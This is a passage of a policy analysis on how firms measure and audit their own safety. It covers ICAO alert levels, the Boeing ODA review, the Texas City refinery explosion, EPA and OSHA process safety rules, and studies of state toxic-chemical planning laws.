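Safety assurance requires a firm to measure its own performance, and ICAO offers a statistical method for deciding when a measurement needs attention. In the fourth edition of the manual, ICAO (2018) calls an alert level a "trigger" and suggests that the firm calculate it from the indicator's own recent history. The firm needs the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean:

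σ = √( Σ(x − μ)² / N )

Here x is each value in turn and N is the number of values. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* then puts three lines on the following year's chart, at one, two and three standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose an airline counts hard landings per 1,000 flights. In its baseline year the monthly rates are 1.8, 2.4, 1.4, 2.2, 1.7, 2.9, 1.6, 2.3, 1.1, 2.6, 1.8 and 2.2. They add up to 24, so the mean is 2.0. The squared differences from the mean add up to 3.0. Dividing by 12 gives 0.25, and the square root of that, 0.5, is the standard deviation.

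| Line | Level for the next year | When it raises an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 1 deviation | 2.5 | Three months in a row are above it |
| Mean + 2 deviations | 3.0 | Two months in a row are above it |
| Mean + 3 deviations | 3.5 | Any single month is above it |

The rules in the last column come from the 2013 edition of the manual. The 2018 edition is less specific and suggests only that action may be needed once the trend passes one or two deviations. Under the 2013 rules, rates of 2.7, 2.6 and 2.8 in successive months raise an alert, although none of them reaches 3.0. A single month at 3.6 also raises an alert, but a single month at 3.2 between two ordinary months does not.

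The rules filter out most ordinary variation. If the monthly rates varied randomly around an unchanged mean, following a normal distribution, the airline would get a false alert in roughly one year out of twenty. ICAO describes an alert as a way to get the attention of managers, who may then take remedial action or decide against it.

### How a slow deterioration can pass unnoticed

At the end of each year, the airline recalculates the lines from that year's data. This keeps them relevant when it buys new aircraft or changes its routes, but it also means the airline compares each year only with the one before.

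Suppose each month's rate of hard landings is 0.3 higher than in the same month a year earlier. In the first year after the baseline, four months are above 2.5, but never two in a row. One month reaches 3.2 and none passes 3.5, so there is no alert. The year's mean is 2.3 and the deviation is still 0.5, so the airline raises its lines to 2.8, 3.3 and 3.8. The next year's rates are also 0.3 higher, so again there is no alert.

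After five years the mean is 3.5, 75% higher than at the start. Half the months are now above 3.5, and any one of them would have raised an alert in the first year. The airline has had no alerts. If it had kept its original alert lines, it would have had one in the third year.

Real data would also vary randomly around each year's mean, and a rise of this size would then trigger an alert in about one year in three. But managers could easily mistake the cause for a few bad months, and the next recalculation would use the higher rates to set the new lines.

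A bad year can also loosen the limits by making the data more variable. If the last month of the baseline year had been 5.0 instead of 2.2, the deviation would have almost doubled, to 0.97, and the top line would have risen from 3.5 to 5.1. A month at 5.0 the following year would then not trigger an alert by itself. ICAO acknowledges in the manual that more volatile data usually produce a more generous alert level.

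Fixed targets are a partial remedy. In ICAO's example, an organisation with 100 runway excursions (aircraft running off the runway) per million movements in 2018 wants to halve the rate by 2022 and sets interim yearly targets of fewer than 78, 64 and 55. Because these targets don't depend on the previous year's results, a slow rise in the rate would show up as a missed target. But ICAO warns that if a firm sets a maximum number of safety reports, people may stop reporting, and if it sets a minimum, they may report trivial matters to reach it.

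ICAO is also cautious about alert levels in general. It considers them best suited to purely technical systems, such as engine monitoring, which produce large amounts of data. They are less reliable where the result depends on how people interact with technology, as it does in a safety management system. Annex 19 therefore doesn't require firms to set an alert level for each indicator. In maintenance, where firms have used alert levels to track component failures, the exact formula for setting them seems to matter little. Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Manual Advisory (AMA) No. 571.101/1* applies three methods to the same data and treats the small differences between the results as insignificant. How often a firm resets its baseline can matter much more, as the hard-landing example shows.

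### Little evidence on accidents

Governments adopted these requirements without strong evidence that they prevent air accidents. Thomas (2012) looked for such evidence in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the country's accident investigator. The shipping panel cited the same review under the year 2011. Thomas searched seven databases for peer-reviewed articles published since 1980 and found 2,009, of which 37 met his criteria. The main criterion was that an article measure numerically how a safety management system, or part of one, affected safety.

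Only 19 of the 37 studies used objective measures, such as accidents, injuries or observed behaviour. The other 18 relied on what people said about safety in their own organisation. Of the studies that used objective measures, 15 dealt with ordinary workplace injuries and only four with rare disasters.

Most results on injuries were favourable. Paint manufacturers in Taiwan and chemical firms in India had fewer accidents if their safety management systems were certified. In Italy, manufacturers with such a system had about 7 accidents a year, compared with about 15 for those without. But careful firms may be more likely to choose such a system, as with the second certificate in Greek shipping. The only randomised trial, at 15 American manufacturing sites, did not report whether safety improved.

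The studies of rare disasters were less encouraging. A European study found that scores from an audit tool for hazardous sites predicted neither injuries nor leaks. An American study found only weak evidence that a site's everyday injury record predicted major accidents, so an airline that tracks injuries to its staff may learn little about the risk of a crash. But on British offshore installations, accident rates were lower where managers were more committed to safety.

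Three of the 37 studies were about aviation. They used surveys to examine maintenance errors in Australia, the factors behind an airline's safety performance in Taiwan, and employees' attitudes in the United Arab Emirates. None compared the accident records of airlines with and without a safety management system.

Thomas tells the industry in his summary that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents, but he writes in the discussion that even the latest research cannot adequately answer the question of whether they do. The second statement fits the evidence on rare disasters better. He also argues that some parts of a system need no trial, just as nobody has run a trial on parachutes. For example, a firm has to find out what caused an accident if it wants to prevent a recurrence.

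He also describes how these systems can decay, which the shipping evidence on paperwork makes plausible. Firms keep adding elements, and few managers would dare to remove one. If the budget is limited, each addition leaves less time and money for the rest, including the parts that matter most. The studies disagreed about which parts those are, so nobody knows. The Flight Safety Foundation's magazine covered the review in an article that raised the question of whether the concept had been "oversold" (Darby (2013), *SMS Under the Microscope*).

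The International Transport Forum's later report, *Safety Management Systems*, says that many experts believe the systems have improved safety management, but that the effect is hard to demonstrate without suitable statistics. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau has since begun studying common deficiencies in airlines' systems, because several of its recent investigations found significant problems in how firms set them up and used them (ATSB's *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*).

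### Boeing: a complete system that staff did not understand

In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that, among other things, ordered an expert review of how large aircraft manufacturers manage safety. The review focused on firms with an "organization designation authorization", under which the FAA lets a company's own employees do some of the government's certification work. Boeing has had one since 2009.

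The panel of government officials and industry experts began work in March 2023. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, used seven surveys and held over 250 interviews at six of the company's locations. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in February 2024, contains the panel's 27 findings and 53 recommendations. One member told the Senate Commerce Committee that the panel, which he called diverse and at times unruly, had agreed on the report without dissent.

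On paper, Boeing's procedures matched both ICAO's framework and the FAA's, but the company had not organised them to ensure that all employees understood their part in the system. The procedures and training were complex and changed constantly, which confused employees, especially across different sites and groups. The panel found people at every level who were unaware of the safety measurements, and employees had trouble telling the measures apart or explaining what they were for. Most employees could not show that they knew about the company's efforts to build a safety culture (Skift, 2024).

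The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company. Some of the people it interviewed, including employees who did certification work for the FAA, doubted that Boeing's reporting channels would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit that did this work to make it more independent, which the panel considered an improvement, but managers could still punish its members through salary decisions or layoff rankings. Fear of retaliation gives employees a reason not to report hazards, and the safety management system can't correct hazards that go unreported.

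Boeing kept revising its safety management system, and the revisions were part of the problem. In terms of the four kinds of stagnation, Boeing's documents were current but its practice had not kept up with them. An auditor who counted revisions, or compared the text with ICAO's list of components, would have rated Boeing well. The panel found the gap because it talked to the staff.

The case doesn't show how Boeing would have behaved under a mandated system, because Part 5 did not cover manufacturers during the panel's review. The law also didn't direct the panel to investigate particular accidents, and the panel did not claim that the confusion had caused any. But it wrote that serious quality problems that became public during its review had increased its concern that safety messages were not reaching the whole workforce.

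The panel gave Boeing six months to draw up an action plan with dates for each recommendation and share it with the FAA. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations in its statement *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), which it updated that September. Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, and the agency said it was tracking the completion of each one. The extension of Part 5 in April 2024 also made safety management a legal duty for manufacturers like Boeing, where it had been voluntary. Neither the tracking nor the legal duty directly shows whether employees now understand the system. Boeing could complete a recommendation about training by issuing a new course, but only another round of interviews or surveys would show whether the course had worked.

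### Shared incident reports and frequent new rules

Defenders of aviation's approach can point out that it relies on more than firms' own systems. The industry also shares information about accidents and near misses, and ICAO revises its rules far more often than the International Maritime Organization has revised the ISM Code.

The country where an accident or serious incident occurs must promptly notify the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, the operator's country and, for all but the smallest aircraft, ICAO. For an accident to one of these larger aircraft, the investigating country sends a preliminary report within 30 days and should, if possible, publish a final report within a year. Investigators also send ICAO data in a standard format with common categories, so that analysts can look for patterns across countries that one airline could not find in its own records,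 such as similar landing-gear failures on the same type of aircraft in Peru and Poland.

Other ICAO programmes collect reports on narrower hazards. According to ICAO's magazine Uniting Aviation, reporting began in 1989 for bird strikes, in 2003 for lasers pointed at aircraft and in 2011 for crew fatigue.

The rules also change often. In November 2025 the 54th amendment to ICAO's annex on air traffic services and the 44th to its annex on aeronautical information became applicable (ICAO (2025)). Many amendments make only small changes, so these totals don't measure how well the rules keep up with new hazards. Important changes can take years to apply. The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes* reports that a recent amendment will give accident investigators immediate and unrestricted access to evidence, but only from November 2028. It also gives a worldwide rate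 of 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024, though one year's change could easily be chance.

This is a good argument for aviation's approach to safety as a whole, but it isn't evidence that the firm's own system works. Countries were exchanging accident reports and amending the annexes long before Annex 19 existed. Aircraft, engines and pilot training have also improved. An airline with a poor safety management system still benefits when another country's investigators find a design fault and the manufacturer fixes it.

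A firm's safety management system also supplies some of the information that others use. If its pilots trust the reporting channel, they will report near misses that would otherwise stay unknown, and regulators can learn from them too. The firm's own data and the shared data will both be poorer if employees fear punishment, as some at Boeing did. The firm's system could therefore improve safety across the industry without making that firm noticeably safer than its rivals, and a comparison between firms would miss the benefit.

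Researchers could use the American extension to measure at least part of the effect. Airlines have been under Part 5 since 2018, while charter and commuter operators have until May 2027 to comply, so researchers could compare how the two groups' safety records change around that date. They would have to allow for operators that adopted a system early. Accidents at a small charter firm are also too rare to show much, so they would need to pool many operators or count incidents instead. But, as in shipping, better reporting could raise the number of reported incidents even if flying became safer.

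## Chemical plants and refineries in the United States

American chemical plants and oil refineries have had to run safety management systems since 1992, six years before the shipping code became binding. Two federal agencies regulate them, often at the same site. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers at the site, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the people around it. OSHA has barely changed its rule in more than thirty years, while EPA has rewritten parts of its own three times since 2017 and proposed a fourth rewrite in February 2026.

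### Fourteen elements and their deadlines

OSHA's Process Safety Management rule took effect on 26 May 1992. Its stated purpose is to protect employees by preventing catastrophic chemical releases or limiting their consequences (OSHA, 1992). It applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. A SAFTENG (2017) training manual lists the 14 required elements, which include written operating procedures, training, equipment maintenance ("mechanical integrity"), a safety review before start-up, and incident investigation.

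The plan starts from a process hazard analysis. A team that includes someone familiar with the process asks what could go wrong at each point in it, such as a valve sticking or a pump stopping. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations and have a team update the analysis at least every five years.

Between these reviews, the employer is supposed to keep the plan up to date through "management of change". According to J. J. Keller's *Process Safety Management*, a compliance checklist, the employer needs written procedures for reviewing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating methods, except for "replacements in kind". A plant can swap a worn pump for an identical one without a review, but if the new pump delivers a higher pressure, staff must first check whether the pipes downstream can take it.

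The employer must also audit its own compliance at least every three years, document a response to each finding and correct the deficiencies. At least one auditor must know the process, but the auditors can all be company employees. The employer has to keep only the two most recent reports, and it doesn't send them to OSHA unless the agency asks.

### What EPA's programme adds

EPA issued its Risk Management Program in 1996. Its accident-prevention requirements for the most hazardous processes were essentially the same as OSHA's. The programme also gives plants duties towards their neighbours. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the agency's latest proposal, a plant must analyse its worst-case release, compile a five-year accident history, coordinate with local emergency services and send EPA a risk management plan, which summarises its system.

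EPA sorts processes into three levels. Program 1 has the fewest duties and covers processes whose worst-case release would not reach the public and which have had no accident with off-site effects in the past five years. Program 3 covers processes under OSHA's rule and those in certain industries. Program 2 covers the rest, often simpler processes at smaller firms.

This gives EPA information that OSHA doesn't routinely receive, including a national count of accidents. But the plan is a summary, so EPA can't tell from it how good the hazard analysis was.

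### Texas City: findings that nobody closed

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 180 people. BP set up a panel at the urging of the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, reported in January 2007 on safety management at BP's five American refineries. The board published its own report on the explosion in March 2007.

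Operators were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. For about three hours they pumped liquid in and let none out. The level gauge covered only the bottom few feet of the 170-foot tower and wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate alarm failed to sound. Liquid overflowed into a "blowdown drum", a vessel with a stack open to the air, and erupted from the top of the stack. An idling truck probably ignited the vapour. Everyone who died was in or near contractors' trailers that the refinery had placed close to the unit.

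Most of the relevant elements of OSHA's rule existed on paper. The refinery had a written start-up procedure that managers certified as current, but it was out of date and operators regularly departed from it. The refinery's hazard analysis did not properly consider overfilling the tower. BP's policy required a safety review before start-up, but nobody carried one out. The refinery had a management-of-change procedure for placing trailers, but people moved into the trailers before staff had finished the review it required. The Chemical Safety Board described a habit of ticking off work that nobody had done.

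In the years before the explosion, BP's own auditors and outside consultants reported decaying equipment and too little spending on maintenance. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Managers responded, but the board judged their efforts too little and too late.

Cost-cutting was one reason the findings stayed open. BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% after it merged with Amoco, the site's previous owner, and the board concluded that cost-cutting had damaged process safety. The Baker Panel also criticized the audits, which relied heavily on BP's own staff and focused more on whether legally required systems were in place than on whether they worked. BP did not always track deficiencies through to correction, so the same findings came up again in later audits.

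Senior managers also judged safety largely by the wrong measure, the rate of personal injuries such as falls and cuts. These injuries happen often enough to be measured monthly, but a faulty level gauge doesn't affect the rate until the tower overflows and hurts someone. The Baker Panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. The injury rate looked good in 2004, although three workers died in major incidents at the refinery that year.

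OSHA's inspectors did not make up for the weak audits. They had visited the refinery several times, mostly after deaths, without recognising the risk of a catastrophe. The Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA had carried out its most thorough type of planned process safety inspection only nine times nationwide in the ten years before the explosion, and never at a refinery.

The main problem at Texas City was that BP's practices no longer matched its written procedures. Updating OSHA's rule would probably have made little difference, because BP was not following the existing version. But the law let BP audit itself and did not require it to show the findings to anyone outside the company, which made it easier to leave them unresolved.

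### A list of chemicals from 1992

Accidents involving reactive chemicals are better evidence that OSHA's requirements themselves have fallen behind. The rule covers flammable liquids and gases as a class, but toxic and reactive chemicals only if they are listed. In 2002 the Chemical Safety Board studied 167 serious accidents caused by uncontrolled chemical reactions, which had killed 108 people since 1980. More than half involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor EPA's process safety rules covered. The board asked OSHA to extend its rule to reactive hazards, but OSHA did not.

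On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders, and wrecked nearby homes. Neither agency's list included ammonium nitrate. President Obama ordered the agencies to review their rules, and that December OSHA asked for public comment on changes that included covering ammonium nitrate, covering more reactive chemicals and requiring outside audits.

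OSHA then consulted small businesses through a review panel, which reported in August 2016. According to EPA, the panel did not fully support outside audits and wanted more study of whether they were needed and whether there were enough qualified, independent auditors. OSHA held another public meeting in 2022, but by mid-2025 it had still not proposed any rule text. The August 2026 edition of the rule, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, still lists preventing catastrophic releases of "reactive" chemicals among its purposes.

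This is technical obsolescence, because accidents kept happening with substances the list left out. Investigators told the regulator about this more than ten years before the explosion at West.

### How a fixed rule can refer to current practice

One provision of OSHA's rule can become stricter without any action by OSHA. It requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". Most of these practices are in standards from private bodies such as the American Petroleum Institute and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. If a committee of engineers learns from an accident that a certain steel corrodes faster than expected, it can revise its inspection standard, and OSHA can then hold plants to the new version.

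Such standards move faster than regulation. Until 2024, EPA let Program 2 plants show compliance by following federal or state design regulations for their industry. It removed that option because some of those regulations lagged behind current practice and gave less protection. EPA's 2026 proposal would cut many requirements but keep this change.

OSHA has also enforced the provision with large fines. In 2009 it proposed $87 million in penalties against BP over Texas City, including about $31 million for 439 alleged failures to follow industry practice on pressure-relief equipment. Most of the rest was for problems that BP had agreed to fix after the explosion but, according to OSHA, had not fixed.

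OSHA's rule doesn't require a plant to rebuild old equipment to a new code when the code the equipment was built to is no longer in general use. The employer must instead determine and document that the equipment is safe to operate. Replacing sound equipment after every revision would be expensive and would create hazards of its own, but this approach leaves the employer to judge whether its own old equipment is safe enough.

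EPA has tried to narrow this gap by explaining how it interprets the same words in its own rule. If a new standard expressly applies to existing equipment, the plant must follow it. If the standard is more protective but does not expressly apply to existing equipment, the plant must evaluate whether its process is still safe given what the industry now knows. A plant can't defend its old equipment by saying the equipment has never caused an accident. The plant's duty therefore depends heavily on whether the committee that wrote the standard made it retroactive, and committee members often work for companies that would have to pay for the upgrades.

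By 2002 the hazard of the blowdown drum at Texas City was well known, but nobody had forced the refinery to act on it. In 1992 OSHA cited the refinery for a similar drum because it released flammable material into the air instead of sending it to a flare to burn safely, but OSHA withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 1997 Amoco replaced the blowdown drum with an identical one, which later overflowed, although Amoco's own standards ruled out new drums of this type. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but managers chose a cheaper option.

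EPA's 2024 rule would have made such decisions more visible. It required hazard analysis teams at Program 3 plants to look for safety gaps between the codes a process was built to and the latest versions. If the plant rejected a recommendation to close a gap, it had to report its reasons to EPA. The 2026 proposal would remove both requirements. EPA says that plants already have to evaluate new standards under another part of the rule, and that the hazard analysis team may be the wrong people to do it. It also fears that teams would stop recording ideas as "recommendations" so that the plant wouldn't have to explain rejecting them. This is a version of the problem Coglianese and Lazer described, in which a firm looks less hard for hazards if finding one creates a burden for it.

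Under the proposal, plants would still have to evaluate new standards, but no longer as part of the hazard analysis they update every five years. EPA would receive no record of what they rejected. Program 2 plants currently tell EPA which codes they use, but the most hazardous plants, those in Program 3, report only the date they last reviewed their safety information. EPA is asking for comments on whether to collect Program 3 plants' codes too, and accepts that some complex sites may use hundreds.

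### An audit requirement adopted, repealed and restored

EPA raised the idea of outside audits in 1995 but did not require them until January 2017. One reason was that poor self-audits had made some accidents worse. The requirement has changed with each administration since.

| EPA rule or proposal | Plants that would need an outside audit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Those with one reportable accident | Repealed in December 2019, before plants had to comply |
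| August 2022 (proposal) | Those with two accidents in five years, or one at a refinery or chemical plant within a mile of another | Replaced by a wider requirement in 2024 |
| March 2024 | Those with one accident, or with dangerous conditions identified by a regulator | Compliance due by 10 May 2027 |
| February 2026, option 1 | None | Proposed |
| February 2026, option 2 | Those with two accidents in five years, for ten years only | Proposed |

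All the versions apply only to Program 2 and Program 3 plants. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that the government paused other key provisions of the 2017 rule and that many never took effect. States and industry groups challenged the 2024 rule in court, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, and in March 2025 EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule. The comment period on the 2026 proposal has since closed. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (August 2026), also a law firm's briefing, said that a final rule was expected later that year. The 2024 requirement stands unless EPA changes it.

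EPA traces the 2017 and 2024 rules to presidential orders and says it wrote the 2026 proposal to match the current administration's priorities. New technology and new kinds of accident had little to do with these reversals. EPA also admits that its inconsistency has created uncertainty for plant owners. A company that hired auditors early, in 2018 or 2025, would have spent money on a requirement that the government then repealed or proposed to repeal. Frequent revision can therefore lead firms to put off preparing for new rules.

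EPA's rules have changed more than its view of the underlying problem. In 2026 it still believes that some plants do not audit themselves adequately, and still agrees that a community should not have to suffer a second accident before an objective outsider examines the plant. Its 2024 and 2026 positions differ mainly on what to do without good evidence. In 2024 EPA thought that one serious accident justified an outside audit. Now it says that it has no numerical evidence that outside audits improve compliance, and that a poor audit could distract a plant from its real hazards. It also cites comments that qualified auditors are scarce.

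But no plant has yet had to undergo an outside audit under either rule, so the rules could not have produced the evidence that EPA says it lacks. EPA has ordered outside audits in settlements with individual plants and says they brought clear benefits, but there have been too few of these audits to show which other plants would gain from them. Cost is a small part of the case for repeal, since dropping the audits altogether would save industry an estimated $7.5 million a year, about 3% of the savings from the whole proposal.

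Option 2 is meant to produce better evidence. Plants with two accidents in five years would need outside audits, EPA would collect the results, and the requirement would expire after ten years unless the agency renewed it. The audits would start three years after the final rule, so if EPA finished the rule at the end of 2026, the trial would run until late 2039. It would also be small, since only 57 plants had more than one accident in 2019–2023.

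EPA suggests comparing each plant's accidents before and after its audit. This comparison would tend to make the audits look effective even if they did nothing. A plant that has just had two accidents in five years has probably had some bad luck as well as bad management, so on average such plants will have fewer accidents in the next five years anyway. EPA would need a comparison group, such as plants that had two accidents before the requirement began.

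Both options would also remove the regulator's power to order an audit because of dangerous conditions at a plant. This is the only audit trigger in the 2024 rule that doesn't depend on an earlier accident. EPA likes the idea in principle but objects that the rule never defined "conditions", so owners could not know what would lead to an audit. It has asked whether a list of specific conditions would solve this. Such a list might include overdue inspections or safety recommendations left open for more than a year, both of which would have been relevant at Texas City.

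### California's refinery rule and Europe's five-year review

California runs its own workplace safety programme and can set stricter rules than OSHA. In August 2012 a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, near San Francisco. Nineteen workers escaped the vapour cloud before or as it ignited, and about 15,000 residents sought medical care. Chevron's specialists had recommended inspecting such pipes more closely years earlier. California responded with a separate safety rule for refineries, which took effect in October 2017.

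The rule deals with weaknesses that the accident exposed. Refineries must study how each process can damage its own equipment, for example through corrosion. They must consider removing a hazard before relying on alarms and procedures, and assess the safety effects of cutting staff. They must also assess their safety culture, and renew this and the other main studies every five years. A companion state rule requires them to report yearly figures, including how many inspections and safety recommendations are overdue. California updated the content of its law within about five years of an accident, while OSHA's rule did not change after West. But California acted only after the accident, and its rule covers only refineries.

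The European Union's Seveso III directive, which has applied since June 2015, gives operators less discretion. Operators of sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must send a public authority a safety report showing that they have identified their major hazards and taken the necessary measures. The authority examines the report and can prohibit operation if the measures are seriously deficient. Operators must review the report at least every five years and after a major accident. The authority can demand an earlier review if new facts or technical knowledge justify it, such as lessons from near misses at other plants, including plants in other countries.

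The directive also relies less on a list of named substances. It covers many substances by hazard class, such as "acutely toxic", using the EU's general system for classifying chemicals, so a newly invented toxic chemical can fall under it without an amendment. It does name some substances individually, including ammonium nitrate.

A five-year review can still become a formality, and an authority with too few specialists may approve reports it has hardly examined. But the European rules ensure that someone outside the company receives the full hazard analysis, while under the American rules the analysis stays at the plant unless an inspector asks for it.

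### Fewer accidents, for reasons that are hard to establish

Accidents at American plants have become less common. EPA counted 147 reportable accidents at 12,396 registered plants in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 plants in 2023. The rate fell from about 12 to 7 accidents per 1,000 plants, a drop of roughly 40%, which is too large to be chance alone. EPA concludes that many plants already had successful prevention programmes before the 2024 rule, and so had less need for new requirements.

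The fall shows that self-audited plants can improve, at least on this measure, but not that the rules caused the improvement or that outside audits would add nothing. As with the shipping code, there is no similar group outside the rules for comparison, and newer equipment or changes in what plants produce may have helped. The plants also report their own accidents. A commenter's analysis that EPA cited in 2022 found that they reported 6.7% late, and nobody knows how many they never reported. The count also gives a toxic release that injures one worker the same weight as an explosion like the one at Texas City, so it is a poor measure of the risk of a disaster.

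Comparisons between states have been inconclusive. In 2019 EPA repealed its requirement to study safer technologies after finding that states and localities that already had similar requirements had accident rates no lower than the national rate. By 2022 it had changed its mind about the evidence. New Jersey, whose rules were central to the comparison, had between zero and two accidents a year in the relevant industries, too few to show whether its requirement worked.

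The figures are more useful for deciding where to send an auditor. Of the 801 plants that had an accident in 2004–2013, 279 (35%) had another within ten years, while 757 plants, or about 6% of those registered at any one time, had at least one accident in 2014–2023. The periods and groups don't match exactly, and large sites with many processes have more accidents. Even so, a plant that has had one accident seems several times as likely as an average plant to have one in the next decade. An audit requirement triggered by one accident would therefore direct auditors towards plants with a much higher risk, although EPA is right that it can't predict which plants will have a second accident.

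Only some states passed toxic-chemical planning laws, so the other states provide a comparison group for testing whether mandatory planning itself reduces harm. The federal rules have no such comparison group.

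## State toxic-chemical planning laws: did the effect last?

In the early 1990s, 14 American states began enforcing laws that required factories to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals. Factories in every state had to report their releases of such chemicals to the federal government each year, so researchers could compare factories that had to plan with those that didn't over many years.

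### What a plant had to do

Each plant had to review its production processes and write its own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. For example, a Massachusetts plant that cleaned metal parts with a solvent might work out how much solvent it bought, how much evaporated and how much left as waste, then compare the cost of a tighter tank lid with that of a water-based cleaner. Massachusetts required the plant to write the plan, but not to make either change.

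Such a law relies on firms finding changes that save them money. Some states added a statewide target, such as a 50% cut by a certain date, but no state penalised anyone for missing it.

The yearly figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that Congress created in 1986. At first it covered about 300 chemicals, and only manufacturers that made or used more than a threshold amount of one of them had to report. Since the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, reporting plants have also had to describe their efforts to prevent pollution.

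### Comparing the changes

A fall in Massachusetts would be weak evidence that the planning law worked, because releases were falling across the country. Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, put the national drop at 45% between 1988 and 1995 and credited the register, because it exposed polluters to public pressure.

*Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2004) gives an example of how a fall in pollution can overstate a rule's effect. Under the Clean Air Act, counties with too much sulphur dioxide in the air face stricter rules, and their air improved faster than that of other counties. But when the economist Michael Greenstone accounted for other differences between the counties, the rules explained only a small part of the improvement, and that part was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

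The main study of the planning laws is by Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*. She used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared how plants changed in states with and without a law. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect = (change at plants with the law) − (change at comparable plants without it)

Suppose average releases fall from 200,000 to 120,000 pounds a year at plants subject to the law, and from 200,000 to 150,000 at other plants. Of the 80,000-pound drop in the first group, 50,000 would probably have happened anyway, so the law's estimated effect is a cut of 30,000 pounds a year.

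Bennear looked at the total weight of chemicals a plant released, its pollution prevention activities, and the number of chemicals it reported. The abstract of *Are management-based regulations effective* highlights favourable results on the first two. Plants covered by a planning law cut their releases by more than comparable plants not covered by one, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by replacing a chemical instead of treating the waste.

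Coglianese and Nash report that plants under the laws reduced toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants, based on the version of the work that Bennear presented at their Harvard workshop. That would be roughly a quarter of the average annual releases in a later study of long-established plants, which were about 252,000 pounds. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ and a few very large plants can shift any average in pounds.

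The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the laws. This may not hold, because states did not adopt the laws at random. A state with strong environmental groups may be more likely both to pass a planning law and to put pressure on its factories in other ways. The estimated effect of the law would then include some of the effect of that pressure.

### Plants that disappear from the data

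The reporting threshold creates a different problem, because it can make a cut in releases look larger than it is. Suppose plants must report their releases of a chemical if they use more than 10,000 pounds of it a year. A plant that uses 10,500 pounds and releases 2,000 of them trims its use to 9,900 pounds. Its releases may fall only to about 1,900 pounds, but it no longer has to report them. A researcher who treats the missing report as zero will record a cut of 2,000 pounds, when the real cut is about 100.

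Bennear examined this with Massachusetts data in *What do we really know* (2008). A project report that EPA published on the research says up to 40% of the state's apparent decline in releases may come from plants that dropped below the reporting threshold. If an analyst ignores this and sorts plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, 45% of the plants may end up in the wrong group.

A comparison between states removes this error only if plants everywhere drop below the threshold at the same rate. A planning law can raise that rate in its own state if using slightly less of a chemical lets a plant avoid both the report and the plan. The law will then look more effective than it is. The number of chemicals a plant reports is especially vulnerable to this error, because it falls by one whether the plant stops using a chemical or just gets below the threshold.

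This makes the size of Bennear's estimated effect less certain than its direction, which is also supported by her result on prevention activities. It doesn't mean that 40% of the effect is false, because the 40% is an upper figure for the total decline in one state, while her estimate is a difference between states.

### Did the effect fade after six years?

Secondary accounts of Bennear's study often say that the effect faded after about six years. Her abstract doesn't mention this, and Coglianese and Nash give only a single overall figure. Anyone basing a review period on the six-year claim should first check it against her estimates for each year.

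States adopted their laws in different years, so only the earliest adopters have data from long after adoption. If their laws were weaker or stronger than the later ones, the estimated effect will change as the later states drop out of the calculation, even if the effect stayed constant in every state. The estimate also becomes less precise with fewer states, so an effect that is no longer statistically significant in year seven may be as large as it was in year six.

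Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, looked directly at change over time, though for a wider group of policies. She followed 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003 to study 38 state pollution prevention programmes. She sorted the programmes' measures into technical help, education, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report. Mandatory planning is not a separate category, so her results can't isolate the effect of the planning duty.

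On average, plants released about 11% less after their state adopted a programme. The reduction was about 23% in states that acted before 1990, but only about 5% in states that acted later, which could have been due to chance. As a check, Bui gave the late states a false adoption date of 1987 and found no significant effect. She concedes that this offers limited reassurance, since the true date had no significant effect in those states either.

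The early states' 23% result has its own weakness, because it depends on a few plants with very short records from before their state's programme. The first state programme dates from 1984 and Bui's data start in 1988, so many plants have no measurements from before adoption. Only 8% of all her yearly observations come from that period.

Bui then let each programme's effect change with the number of years since adoption. She ran the analysis for all reported chemicals and again without those the Clean Air Act also regulates. These results cover states without a numerical reduction target.

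| Programme | All reported chemicals | Without Clean Air Act chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Education, early states | Large reduction at first, which fades | Large reduction on adoption |
| Technical help, early states | Higher releases at first, a difference that shrinks | Reduction that slowly grows |
| Technical help, late states | Effect that grows | Large reduction at once, which shrinks |

Some effects faded and others grew. Whether the effect of technical help faded or grew depends on which chemicals the calculation includes. This is evidence that effects change over time, but not that they last for any particular number of years.

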